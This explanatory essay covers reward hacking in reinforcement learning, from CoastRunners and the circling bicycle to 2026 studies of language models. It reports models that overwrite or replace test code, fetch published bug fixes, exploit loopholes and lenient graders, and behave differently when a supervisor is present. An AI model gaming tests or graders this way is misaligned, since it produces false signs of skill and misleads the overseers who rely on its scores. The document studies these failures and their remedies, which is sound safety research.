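Language models start with a lot of knowledge, so they might avoid tampering, or find it sooner. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and tested four models from 2025 without further training. The prompt contained the board drawn in characters, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but did not mention a goal or a reward. Each episode lasted up to 50 steps, and the scores in Tomato Watering were as follows.

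| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Çağatan and Zhao compare these scores with maximums of about 55 and 15, but those apply to 100-step episodes. In 50 steps, an agent can earn about 27 in the bucket. GPT-5-mini's visible reward exceeds its hidden score by about 10 points, which corresponds to roughly 20 steps in the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's two scores are identical, so it apparently never entered the bucket. None of the models seems to have watered well. If eight plants start watered, doing nothing for 50 steps gives a hidden score of about 4.

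These results are weak evidence of reward hacking. The models received no reward and no description of one, so they can't have entered the bucket to get reward. They may have wandered in or mistaken it for a goal. In another gridworld, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score for not resisting shutdown, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the other worlds. The models performed very badly before training. In two of the worlds, the visible reward differs from the hidden score, and training opened a gap between them. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure because they think the models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy straight away, and then settle on it before they discover the safe one.

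This explanation does not fit the largest model's results in the Absent Supervisor world. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes there, and in those episodes the agent loses 30 points if it takes a short route to the goal that crosses a certain tile. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points whenever the agent crosses the tile, because the designer wants it to take the longer route whether or not anyone is watching.

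Suppose reaching the goal earns about 40 points by either route. An agent that always takes the short route loses 30 points of visible reward in half of the episodes, so its visible reward averages 25 and its hidden score is 10. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended at about these values. An agent that takes the long route only under supervision gets a visible reward of 40 and a hidden score of 25, which is about what the 14-billion-parameter model reached. That model had probably learned the long route and used it only when the short one lost points. More exploration would not have corrected this, because the short route earns more visible reward when the supervisor is absent.

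The failure of the fixes that Çağatan and Zhao tried is consistent with this reading. They gave the models more detailed feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for varying their output. None of these led to the safe policy in Absent Supervisor. The exploration prompts delayed the unsafe policy, but the models returned to it once they had found the more rewarding route.

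In a world called Island Navigation, training can fail even though the reward is not faulty. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the water, which ends the episode. It loses a point for each step, so an agent that drowns quickly scores better than one that wanders around without finding the goal. Most of the trained models learned to head for the water, but one run with the largest model learned to reach the goal and scored near the maximum. As with the walkers that froze in front of obstacles, the intended policy earned the highest reward, but poor attempts at it scored worse than giving up.

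Boat Race, in which the agent should sail laps around a track, is a better candidate for a shortcut that blocks a skill. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point with every step. Stepping on and off the same arrow therefore earns a point every two steps, or 25 points in 50 steps. Sailing laps earns about the same. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without training and averaged 24 points of visible reward, with a hidden score of 48. The trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models moved back and forth on one arrow and ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

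Training compared four attempts at a time and reinforced those that did better than the group's average. If all four attempts use the same arrow, there is no lap to reinforce, and the reward does not encourage the model to search for one. Çağatan and Zhao report that the trained models never tried the full-lap policy. In a separate test without training, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, so an instruction can lead to behavior that the reward alone does not encourage. Repeating the training with a penalty for leaving an arrow backwards that cancels the points for entering it could show whether the easy points kept the trained models from learning laps.

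## A racing boat and a bicycle that learned to go in circles

The models that stepped on and off a single arrow in the Boat Race gridworld had a well-known predecessor in CoastRunners, a computer game in which the player steers a boat around a course and tries to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts that the company assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced and included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning.

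The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat hits them. It drove in a large circle, timed so that it reached each target just as the target came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

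The targets could have worked as stepping stones, since a boat that learns to get from each target to the next is learning the course. But they give points again every time they reappear, so the boat could keep scoring with only three of them. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. The term doesn't quite fit, because a shaping reward supplements a reward for reaching the goal, and OpenAI describes a score that came from the targets. If the score was the whole reward, a perfect learner would also have ended up in the lagoon.

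The boat is therefore good evidence that an agent can exploit rewards for intermediate steps as a shortcut, but weak evidence that the shortcut kept it from learning to race. Even an agent that already raced perfectly would have scored higher by switching to the lagoon. OpenAI does not report whether the agent ever finished the course during training.

### Paid for approaching, not charged for leaving

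In the bicycle case, the researchers added the faulty reward themselves. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent then drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture on shaping (*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, 2016).

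Suppose the agent gets one point for each metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses none for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns 60 points per 188-metre lap, because the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres farther away. After 17 laps, or about 3.2 kilometres, the agent has earned more than the straight ride earns. Circling earns only a third as many points per metre, but the agent can keep doing it indefinitely.

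Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to its goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) reports that they steered it to a point 1,000 metres from the start, using one neural network for balance and another for steering. Circling therefore did not permanently prevent the bicycle from learning the skill, though using two networks may have helped as much as any correction to the reward.

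Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Every move loses 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each forward move from one position to the next. A bicycle that rides straight from the first position to the goal now gets 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. One that keeps moving forward and back gets 2 − 1 = 1 point per round trip, and can repeat the trip indefinitely.

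Whether riding to the goal or shuttling back and forth is better depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait. With $\gamma = 0.99$, riding to the goal is worth about 103 points and shuttling about 51. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the goal is worth about 106 and shuttling about 501, so the agent that gives more weight to later rewards goes in circles.

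### Why practice stops before the skill pays

The boat and the bicycle could get more reward from circling than from the intended behaviour. A shortcut that gives far less reward than the finished skill can also stop a single policy from learning that skill, as in the following example, devised for this report.

An agent chooses between two actions. The shortcut always gives a reward of 1. The intended action gives 10 when it succeeds, but the agent still succeeds only 1% of the time, so the average reward is 0.1. At a success rate of 10%, the two actions would have the same average reward, and with perfect skill the intended one would give ten times as much as the shortcut.

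The policy has a numerical preference for each action, and it chooses an action with a probability proportional to $e$ raised to that preference (a softmax policy). Policy-gradient methods raise the preference for actions that pay more than the policy's current average and lower it for the others. With a step size of 1, the expected change in the preference $\theta_a$ for action $a$ is

$$\Delta\theta_a = \pi(a)\,(r_a - \bar r)$$

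where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the action, $r_a$ what it pays on average and $\bar r$ the average over both actions. If the policy starts by choosing both equally often, $\bar r = 0.55$, and the first update is

$$\text{shortcut: } 0.5 \times (1 - 0.55) = +0.225$$
$$\text{intended: } 0.5 \times (0.1 - 0.55) = -0.225$$

The update is correct in that the shortcut is the better choice for an agent this clumsy. But the agent gets better at the intended action only by trying it, and the formula doesn't account for the reward an action might bring after more practice.

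To see how much practice the policy loses, suppose it makes 100 choices per update and its success rate stays at 1% until it has tried the intended action 1,000 times.

| Updates | Chance of choosing the intended action | Attempts so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 7% | about 210 |
| 60 | 1% | about 320 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | about 480 |
| 1 million | 0.00006% | about 870 |

A policy that kept choosing both actions equally often would complete its 1,000 attempts in 20 updates, but this one needs more than ten million updates. In a training run of ordinary length, its success rate never reaches 10%, the rate at which the two actions would be equal.

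The result is less drastic if the skill improves gradually. If every 100 attempts add one percentage point, each attempt at the intended action narrows the gap slightly, and the policy reaches 10% after roughly 3,000 updates, compared with 18 updates at even odds. This assumes the agent forgets nothing. In a neural network, training on the shortcut changes the same weights, so an unpractised skill may well decay, and the policy might then never reach 10%.

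These figures also describe average updates, while individual updates depend on luck. An early success earns a reward of 10 and can push the policy towards the intended action. But luck can also trap a policy, even when the better action needs no practice. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) analyses a policy that chooses between two actions and learns by an update rule called natural policy gradient, with a fixed number, the baseline, subtracted from each reward. If the baseline is negative, subtracting it turns even a reward of zero into a positive number, so an action that earns nothing becomes more probable each time the policy chooses it. The paper proves that such a policy has a chance above zero of choosing the worse action forever. By its formula, that chance is at least 38% for a policy that starts with a 27% chance of choosing the better action, a step size of 0.5 and a baseline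 of −1. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves a similar result for another update rule.

Ordinary softmax policies have a milder form of the problem, because they are very slow to move away from a poor action. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) explains that the updates shrink almost to nothing once a policy puts nearly all its probability on such an action. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, add that a policy with several actions can get stuck through its own updates. When it samples a rare bad action and the update lowers the preference for it, most of the freed probability goes to the current favourite, because that action already has the largest share. The best action can even lose probability at first.

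Mei and Osband make the update depend on how surprising an action was as well as how much reward it brought. They prove that their method escapes much faster in simple settings, and it also recovered faster from bad starting points in a test with a neural network.

Such methods help when the rare action is already the better one but the policy has been slow to shift toward it. In the example above, the intended action is worse than the shortcut until the agent has practised it, so a method that immediately found the best available action would choose the shortcut even sooner.

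### Paying for progress and taking the payment back

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a remedy for circling in 1999, called potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ (each situation the agent can be in) a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the normal reward plus

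$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back loses about as much. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also has 9, and $\gamma = 1$. A step forward still earns −1 + 3 = 2 points, but a step back now loses 1 + 3 = 4. A round trip therefore loses 2 points, as it would without shaping.

The proof that this holds in general takes one line of algebra. Over a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted bonuses add up to

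$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})]$$

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, which mathematicians call telescoping, and only two terms remain:

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still best. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a topography, in which no route back to its starting point yields a net benefit.

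For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so that riding away loses as much reward as riding the same distance closer gains. Klassen also describes a gridworld in which the agent has to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state includes the flags already collected, and the potential rises with each one. This would also suit the boat if the state recorded how much of the course it had completed. If the potential depended only on the boat's position, a full lap in a race with several laps would earn no bonus either, because it ends where it began.

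Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping takes back each bonus on the following step, but the last step of an episode has no step after it. The potential of every final state therefore has to be zero, including the state in which training cuts an episode off.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, tested the theorem in a tiny world that shows why this matters. The agent needs two steps forward to finish and earn 1 point, waiting costs 0.1 points per step, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. They tried four sets of potentials, one of them with values 10 to 20 times as large as the reward, and going forward remained the best policy each time. But if the final state had a potential of −3 and the others had zero, finishing would be worth about −1.5 and waiting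 forever −1. The agent would then do better never to finish. (Klassen's goal can safely have a potential of 9 because that example assumes that every policy gets there sooner or later.)

### What shaping leaves as it was

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, so if that reward is the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon remains the best policy under any potential. Before shaping can help, the designer has to add a reward for finishing that is worth more than circling, or stop the targets from giving points more than once. Müller and Kudenko similarly note that shaping cannot create the incentive to reach a goal, which has to come from the original reward.

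Shaping also cannot make a clumsy attempt worth more than the shortcut. The telescoping argument applies to every policy, so shaping leaves their ranking unchanged. In the two-action example, always trying the intended action at a 1% success rate is 0.9 points worse than always taking the shortcut, and no choice of potential changes that difference. A designer could give 5 points for getting halfway through the intended action, but the agent would lose them whenever the attempt failed. The bonus may still help it learn which part of the action went wrong.

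In Avida, programs kept the bonuses that made EQU evolvable, and those with simple functions gained a lasting advantage. A similar bonus of 2 points for each attempt at the intended action would make that action worth 2.1, and the policy would practise it. However, the policy might then learn to collect the bonus by making attempts that never succeed, which would be another shortcut like the boat's circling in the lagoon. To prevent this, the designer would have to withdraw the bonus once the success rate had passed 10%.

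Demonstrations avoid some of this trouble, and OpenAI suggests them for the boat. If the agent in the example first learned from an expert until it succeeded 15% of the time, the intended action would be worth 1.5 from the start. If the agent chose the two actions equally often, the average reward would be 1.25, and the first update would raise the preference for the intended action by 0.125. For the boat, demonstrations would help only as long as they replaced the score, because an agent that went back to training on the score could still earn more in the lagoon.

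The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly an agent finds the best policy. Wiewiora studied agents that keep a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the future reward after taking that action. He proved that shaping has the same effect on such an agent as adding the potential to its initial Q-values and then training it without shaping. The potential thus works as a first guess, which experience gradually corrects. Wiewiora points out that an agent still has to reach the goal at least once before it can learn the best way there, and that this can take time exponential in the size of the problem if the initial values are too low.

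Müller and Kudenko give an example on a 25-by-25 grid, where they used the ideal potential, the true value of each state under the best policy. With initial Q-values of 0.01 the agent learned quickly and reliably, but with initial values of 1 or −1 it did not converge within 100,000 steps. Values of 1 are too optimistic, so the agent has to try every action in every state, possibly several times, before it can tell which are good. With values of −1, almost any action it tries looks better than the ones it hasn't tried, so it can settle on a poor one.

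*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) reaches a compatible conclusion about agents that explore by choosing a random action a fixed fraction of the time. Shaping does not make their exploration more efficient, and the paper attributes any faster learning in practice to the changed starting values.

### One policy, no archive

In the two-action example, a population with separate places for different policies could keep the half-learned skill. Suppose half of the 100 choices per update go to a second policy that is scored only on the intended action, like the jumping specialists in Huizinga and Clune's algorithm. This policy uses half of the training budget, makes 50 attempts per update, and reaches its 1,000 attempts after 20 updates. The designer can then replace the main policy with a copy of it, much as POET copied the upright walker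 back to the flat course.

Adding more policies without giving them separate places would help much less. Ten policies that start alike and train on the same total reward would all drift towards the shortcut, with only chance differences between them. An evolving population also has the advantage that its candidates differ in skill from the start. If a mutation produces a candidate that succeeds 12% of the time, that candidate can outscore the shortcut right away. A single policy has to develop the skill through its own attempts, which become rarer as it improves at collecting reward.

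The simplest substitute for an archive is to guarantee a minimum amount of exploration. If the policy chooses at random 10% of the time, it tries the intended action in at least 5% of its choices and completes 1,000 attempts within 200 updates. This works when the skill is a single action. But if the skill requires five unlikely actions in a row, each chosen with a probability of 5%, the policy performs the whole sequence about once in 3 million attempts.

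Saved copies of the policy from earlier in training are a crude archive too. A designer can return to a copy from before the agent started circling, but this helps only if the skill had begun to develop by then and someone can tell which copy has it. Further training on the same reward would probably make the agent circle again. An archive of boats sorted by how much of the course they complete would be more useful, because a boat that finishes the race would not have to outscore the one circling in the lagoon to stay in the archive.

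## Language models that pass the test without solving the task

The boat and bicycle agents started training with no skill, but a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. It can usually write working programs and solve some mathematics problems. Developers then train it further on tasks that a program can grade, either by comparing the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running the model's code on a set of tests.

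A grader can accept an answer that doesn't solve the task. Code may pass the available tests but fail on other inputs, or the model may be able to interfere with the tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes coding agents that obtained published fixes for the bugs they were supposed to repair. It warns that training can reinforce such behaviour and raise scores without improving performance on the task. A model that learns to satisfy the grader this way may also stop learning the task.

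### Grading attempts in groups

Many of these models learn through an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the grader gives each attempt a reward $r$. The algorithm then compares each reward with those of the whole group:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

$A$ is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

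Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If one attempt is a successful hack and the other seven fail, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The hack's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about 2.65.

| Eight attempts | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each real solution | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
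| 1 hack, 7 failures | 2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| 1 hack, 1 real solution, 6 failures | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 hack, 6 real solutions, 1 failure | 0.38 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 passes of either kind | 0 | 0 | – |

One of the seven failures in the top row may have been nearly right, but training discourages it as much as the others. When all eight attempts pass, whether through hacks or real solutions, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula then divides zero by zero, which programs avoid by adding a tiny number to the denominator.) Çağatan and Zhao's trained gridworld models that all used the same arrow were probably in this position.

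The push towards a hack weakens as real solutions become more frequent, from 2.65 to 0.38 in the table. But a real solution never gets a larger advantage than a hack in the same group.

A model's reward can therefore rise while its skill falls. Suppose the grader at first accepts 50% of a model's answers and a fifth of those are hacks, so 40% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 80%, but three fifths of those are hacks, so only 32% are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the general condition. Correctness falls when the correct share of accepted answers shrinks by a larger factor than the acceptance rate grows. The paper also proves that nobody can detect hacks from the grader's verdicts alone, however complete the training record, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct.

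### Coding models that return to the exploit

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained the same models on the same tasks with and without the shortcut, a comparison missing from the work on the mazes and Tomato Watering. The models were Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion), and the tasks were medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. With the shortcut, the model could also overwrite the code that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested it.

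Training lasted 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. Both models went through the same three phases in all five repetitions:

- In the first ten steps or so, they often replaced the tests, but mostly with tests that their own programs failed.
- From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded.
- After that, they went back to replacing the tests, now with versions that any program would pass, and this soon dominated.

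Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to the exploit because solving the problems earned too little reward. When they used easy and medium problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to the exploit, although it was still available. Llama, which solved fewer problems, did return. In a second test, Wu and Tang capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each update, with caps ranging from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to the exploit.

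These results fit the group arithmetic, in which a lone hack among failures gets a much larger advantage than a hack among solutions. They also resemble the competition that Ochs and Desai modelled, except that here the slower route can win if it starts earning reward early enough. Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing answer looks like and so made the second exploit more effective, but they did not test this.

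After training, they measured how many problems each model solved when it could not change the tests. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of programming exercises not used in training. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Hack rate | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, no exploit | 2.5 | 15.2 | 68.2 | 52.4 |
| Phi-4-mini, exploit available | 99.9 | 1.2 | 57.3 | 48.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, exploit and remedy | 24.9 | 12.0 | 65.2 | 51.0 |
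| Llama-3.2-3B, no exploit | 1.9 | 6.8 | 48.7 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, exploit available | 78.9 | 1.9 | 43.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, exploit and remedy | 15.1 | 5.1 | 47.6 | 41.8 |

Because of the exploit, both models clearly lost most of the LeetCode performance they would otherwise have had. The exploit also meets the four conditions for a blocking shortcut. The models could hack reliably before they could solve problems reliably. A hack earned the full 3.5 points, while a program that failed a single test earned 0.5. A correct program earned no more than a hack, and a single policy had to produce both. At a hack rate of 99.9%, about 98% of groups of 16 attempts would consist entirely of hacks, so training would almost never update the policy.

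The remedy uses the model's internal activations. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that differ in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the difference in activations between the two versions. This gave them a direction inside the model along which hacking attempts scored higher than honest ones. During training, they calculated each attempt's score $z$ along this direction, in standard deviations from the group's average. If $z$ was positive, they changed the reward to

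$$r' = r\,(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z))$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0.5 at $z = 0$ towards 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. (They describe taking the activations at the end of the prompt, but all attempts at a problem share the prompt, so they presumably mean the end of the attempt.)

The hack rate of Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ to 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$, probably because hacking began to earn less than an honest failure. For a hack with $z = 1$, $\sigma(z)$ is about 0.73. At $\alpha = 1$, its reward shrinks from 3.5 to about 0.9, which is still more than the 0.5 points for an honest program that compiles but fails. At $\alpha = 2$, its reward is about −1.6.

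Wu and Tang also tried the remedy on two newer models that had already been through reinforcement learning. With the exploit available, Qwen3-4B hacked 79.0% of the time and solved 11.5% of the LeetCode problems. With the remedy, it hacked 18.1% of the time and solved 20.1%. Qwen3-8B improved similarly.

### A mathematics model that stopped solving problems

Skill can also rise at first and collapse later. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The training reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. They measured real performance separately, on problems without the loophole.

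| Training method | Best true reward | After 1 pass through the data | After 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Preference for flat minima | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Constraint, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Constraint, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Constraint, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

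The constraint limits which way training can move the model's weights. Deng and colleagues first trained the model briefly on clean worked examples and found the main directions in which this changed each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions:

$$G' = U \Lambda U^{\top} G$$

$G$ is the original update, the columns of $U$ are the clean directions, and $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the directions that mattered more in the clean training.

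They chose this method because hacking seemed to change the direction in which training moved the weights. In a run without hacking, the main direction of change after 20 steps had an average similarity of around 0.8 to the one after 80 steps, where 1 means identical. In a run with hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity fell below 0.1.

The constraint preserved the model's performance but hardly raised it above the peak reached in ordinary training. Deng and colleagues compare the directions of clean and hacking runs but give no true reward for a clean reinforcement-learning run, so we don't know how much further the model could have improved. A constraint that only slowed all learning might produce similar numbers. The constrained runs might also have collapsed later. Deng and colleagues describe the runs with five and ten directions as free of hacking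 until step 200, and their batch settings suggest that two passes through the data take about 190 steps. They present the work as a preliminary study.

In the ordinary run, the model solved about half of the problems at its best before the hack replaced this behaviour, so the loophole did not keep it from reaching that level.

### Scores and skills that rise together

Models don't always find an available shortcut. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models had to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target, but they could also earn the reward by changing the puzzle or its test. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six improved at the real puzzle.

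Khalifa and colleagues then took models that hadn't learned to cheat and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Several then learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one cheated in more than 96% of its final answers. Some stopped improving at the puzzle before they started cheating. Others had been solving it correctly but switched to cheating, which the researchers call "unlearning". Only the first pattern looks like a search that got stuck and then found an easier way to get the reward.

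EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless someone asked them to look for hacks. The project used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. This may explain why a Qwen 3 model learned to hack much faster in Wu and Tang's experiment, where the same exploit worked on every problem.

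A model that exploits its grader can still improve at the task for a while. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models graded answers to medical questions against lists of criteria. With a weak grader, performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, rose until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, performance was still rising at the end of training. The paper concludes that real improvement and exploitation happen together. This is possible when a better answer still earns more reward than a worse one that exploits the same weakness.

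Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, saw a similar eventual decline in clinical counselling and creative writing. Their remedy automates the repeated patching that Sims and Krcah did by hand. A language model periodically reads some of the answers produced in training and writes penalties for bad habits that the grader seems to reward. These penalties allowed training to continue longer and improved results on outside benchmarks.

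Rewards for intermediate steps can themselves cause the decline, as they did for the boat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format, so it could collect points without finding the right answer. Early in training, its score and its accuracy rose together. Later, the share of held-out questions it answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training score stayed around 0.50.

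Hacking also carries over to new problems more in some kinds of task than in others. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded hacking. They then tested it on tasks from two coding benchmarks, altered so that a model can pass them only by cheating. Its hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only slightly on the SWE-bench tasks.

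Stronger models may be somewhat less prone to shortcuts because they can get more reward by solving the task. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible and held-out tests, and finds smaller gaps for more capable models. This is consistent with Wu and Tang's finding about scarce rewards, but *SpecBench* compares finished models and doesn't show how training changed them.

### When every attempt gets full marks

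A model can stop learning even when it doesn't cheat if the grader is too lenient. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model explains why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an action. An explanation should name only the features that decided the case, such as the tool or the user's role. Because the researchers had written the rules as programs, they could calculate exactly which features mattered and score each explanation from 0 to 1.

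The model scored 0.731 before reinforcement learning. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained copies of it with different rewards, for 150 steps each:

- A reward based on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871 on average over two runs.
- A reward for stating the right decision, whatever the reasons, left the true score at 0.714, about where it had started.
- A reward for naming enough features to settle the decision, with no deduction for irrelevant ones, lowered the true score to 0.667. The model learned to name nearly everything.

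When the reward depended only on the decision, the model got nearly every decision right from the start. All attempts in a group then earned the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. This is an example of the case in the bottom row of the earlier table. The model got little or no worse, but it did not make the 0.14-point gain that came from training on the exact score.

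This is the clearest evidence here that a saturated reward can keep a model from acquiring skill. But the exact score both removed the ceiling and rewarded the skill directly, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The study is also small, and the final scores come from 96 test cases.

Learning can also stall while the score is still rising. In one test in *VeriGate* (2026), a second model graded the individual steps of a solution. The score for the steps rose quickly, but the share of correct final answers stayed nearly flat. The paper's own method relies mainly on the final answer and uses the step grades only when the final answers give GRPO no learning signal.

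A ceiling might also explain why some models give up a skill they could keep alongside the hack. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with much the same exploit as Wu and Tang used. Before training, the model tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of cases. After training, 79% of its answers were hacks, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still tried to overwrite the tests. Those correct solutions earned no more than the hack alone would have. In some runs, pure hacks replaced some of them towards the end of training. This resembles the decay predicted in the first section for skills that a model can still use alongside a shortcut but that earn no extra reward.

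### Making a hack worth less than a solution

If the designer can detect hacks, even a modest penalty gives them a lower reward than real solutions. Khalifa and colleagues gave a detected hack between 0.25 and 0.75 points, compared with 1 for a real solution and 0 for a failure. They tested this on the model that had been most prone to cheating. Cheating fell below 20% of answers, and the model's true reward recovered and kept improving throughout training.

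Suppose a group contains one real solution and seven hacks. Without a penalty, all eight have an advantage of zero. If a penalty lowers each hack's reward to 0.25, the solution's advantage is 2.65 and each hack's is −0.38. But if all eight attempts are hacks, the advantages are again zero, so the penalty works only if the model still sometimes solves the problem.

A partial penalty has another weakness on problems the model can't solve. If one hack earns 0.25 and the other seven attempts fail, the hack's advantage is 2.65, the same as without the penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward. To remove this incentive, the designer has to reward a hack no more than a failure.

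Wong and colleagues did so by setting the penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. When the penalty fell on every hack and nothing else, hacking stayed at about 0%, and the models solved more problems than models trained without the exploit. This surprised Wong and colleagues, who have no explanation for it. Removing hacks from the updates without penalising them also worked, though hacking rose to 0.9%.

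Stopping the cheating does not guarantee that the skill returns. Khalifa and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that forbade changing the tests. Cheating fell even faster than with penalties, but under the stricter wording the true reward dropped to zero. They got the best result by removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning began. The model then hardly ever cheated, and its true reward reached about 0.78.

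### Losing a skill or no longer using it

In Avida, no population evolved EQU unless simpler functions also earned a reward. Wu and Tang's models got no points for passing only some of the tests, yet without the exploit they still solved LeetCode problems, because pretraining had already given them many of the intermediate skills. This suggests that hacking may stop a language model from using a skill without stopping it from acquiring one, which is an objection to the idea that an easy reward blocks the way to the skill.

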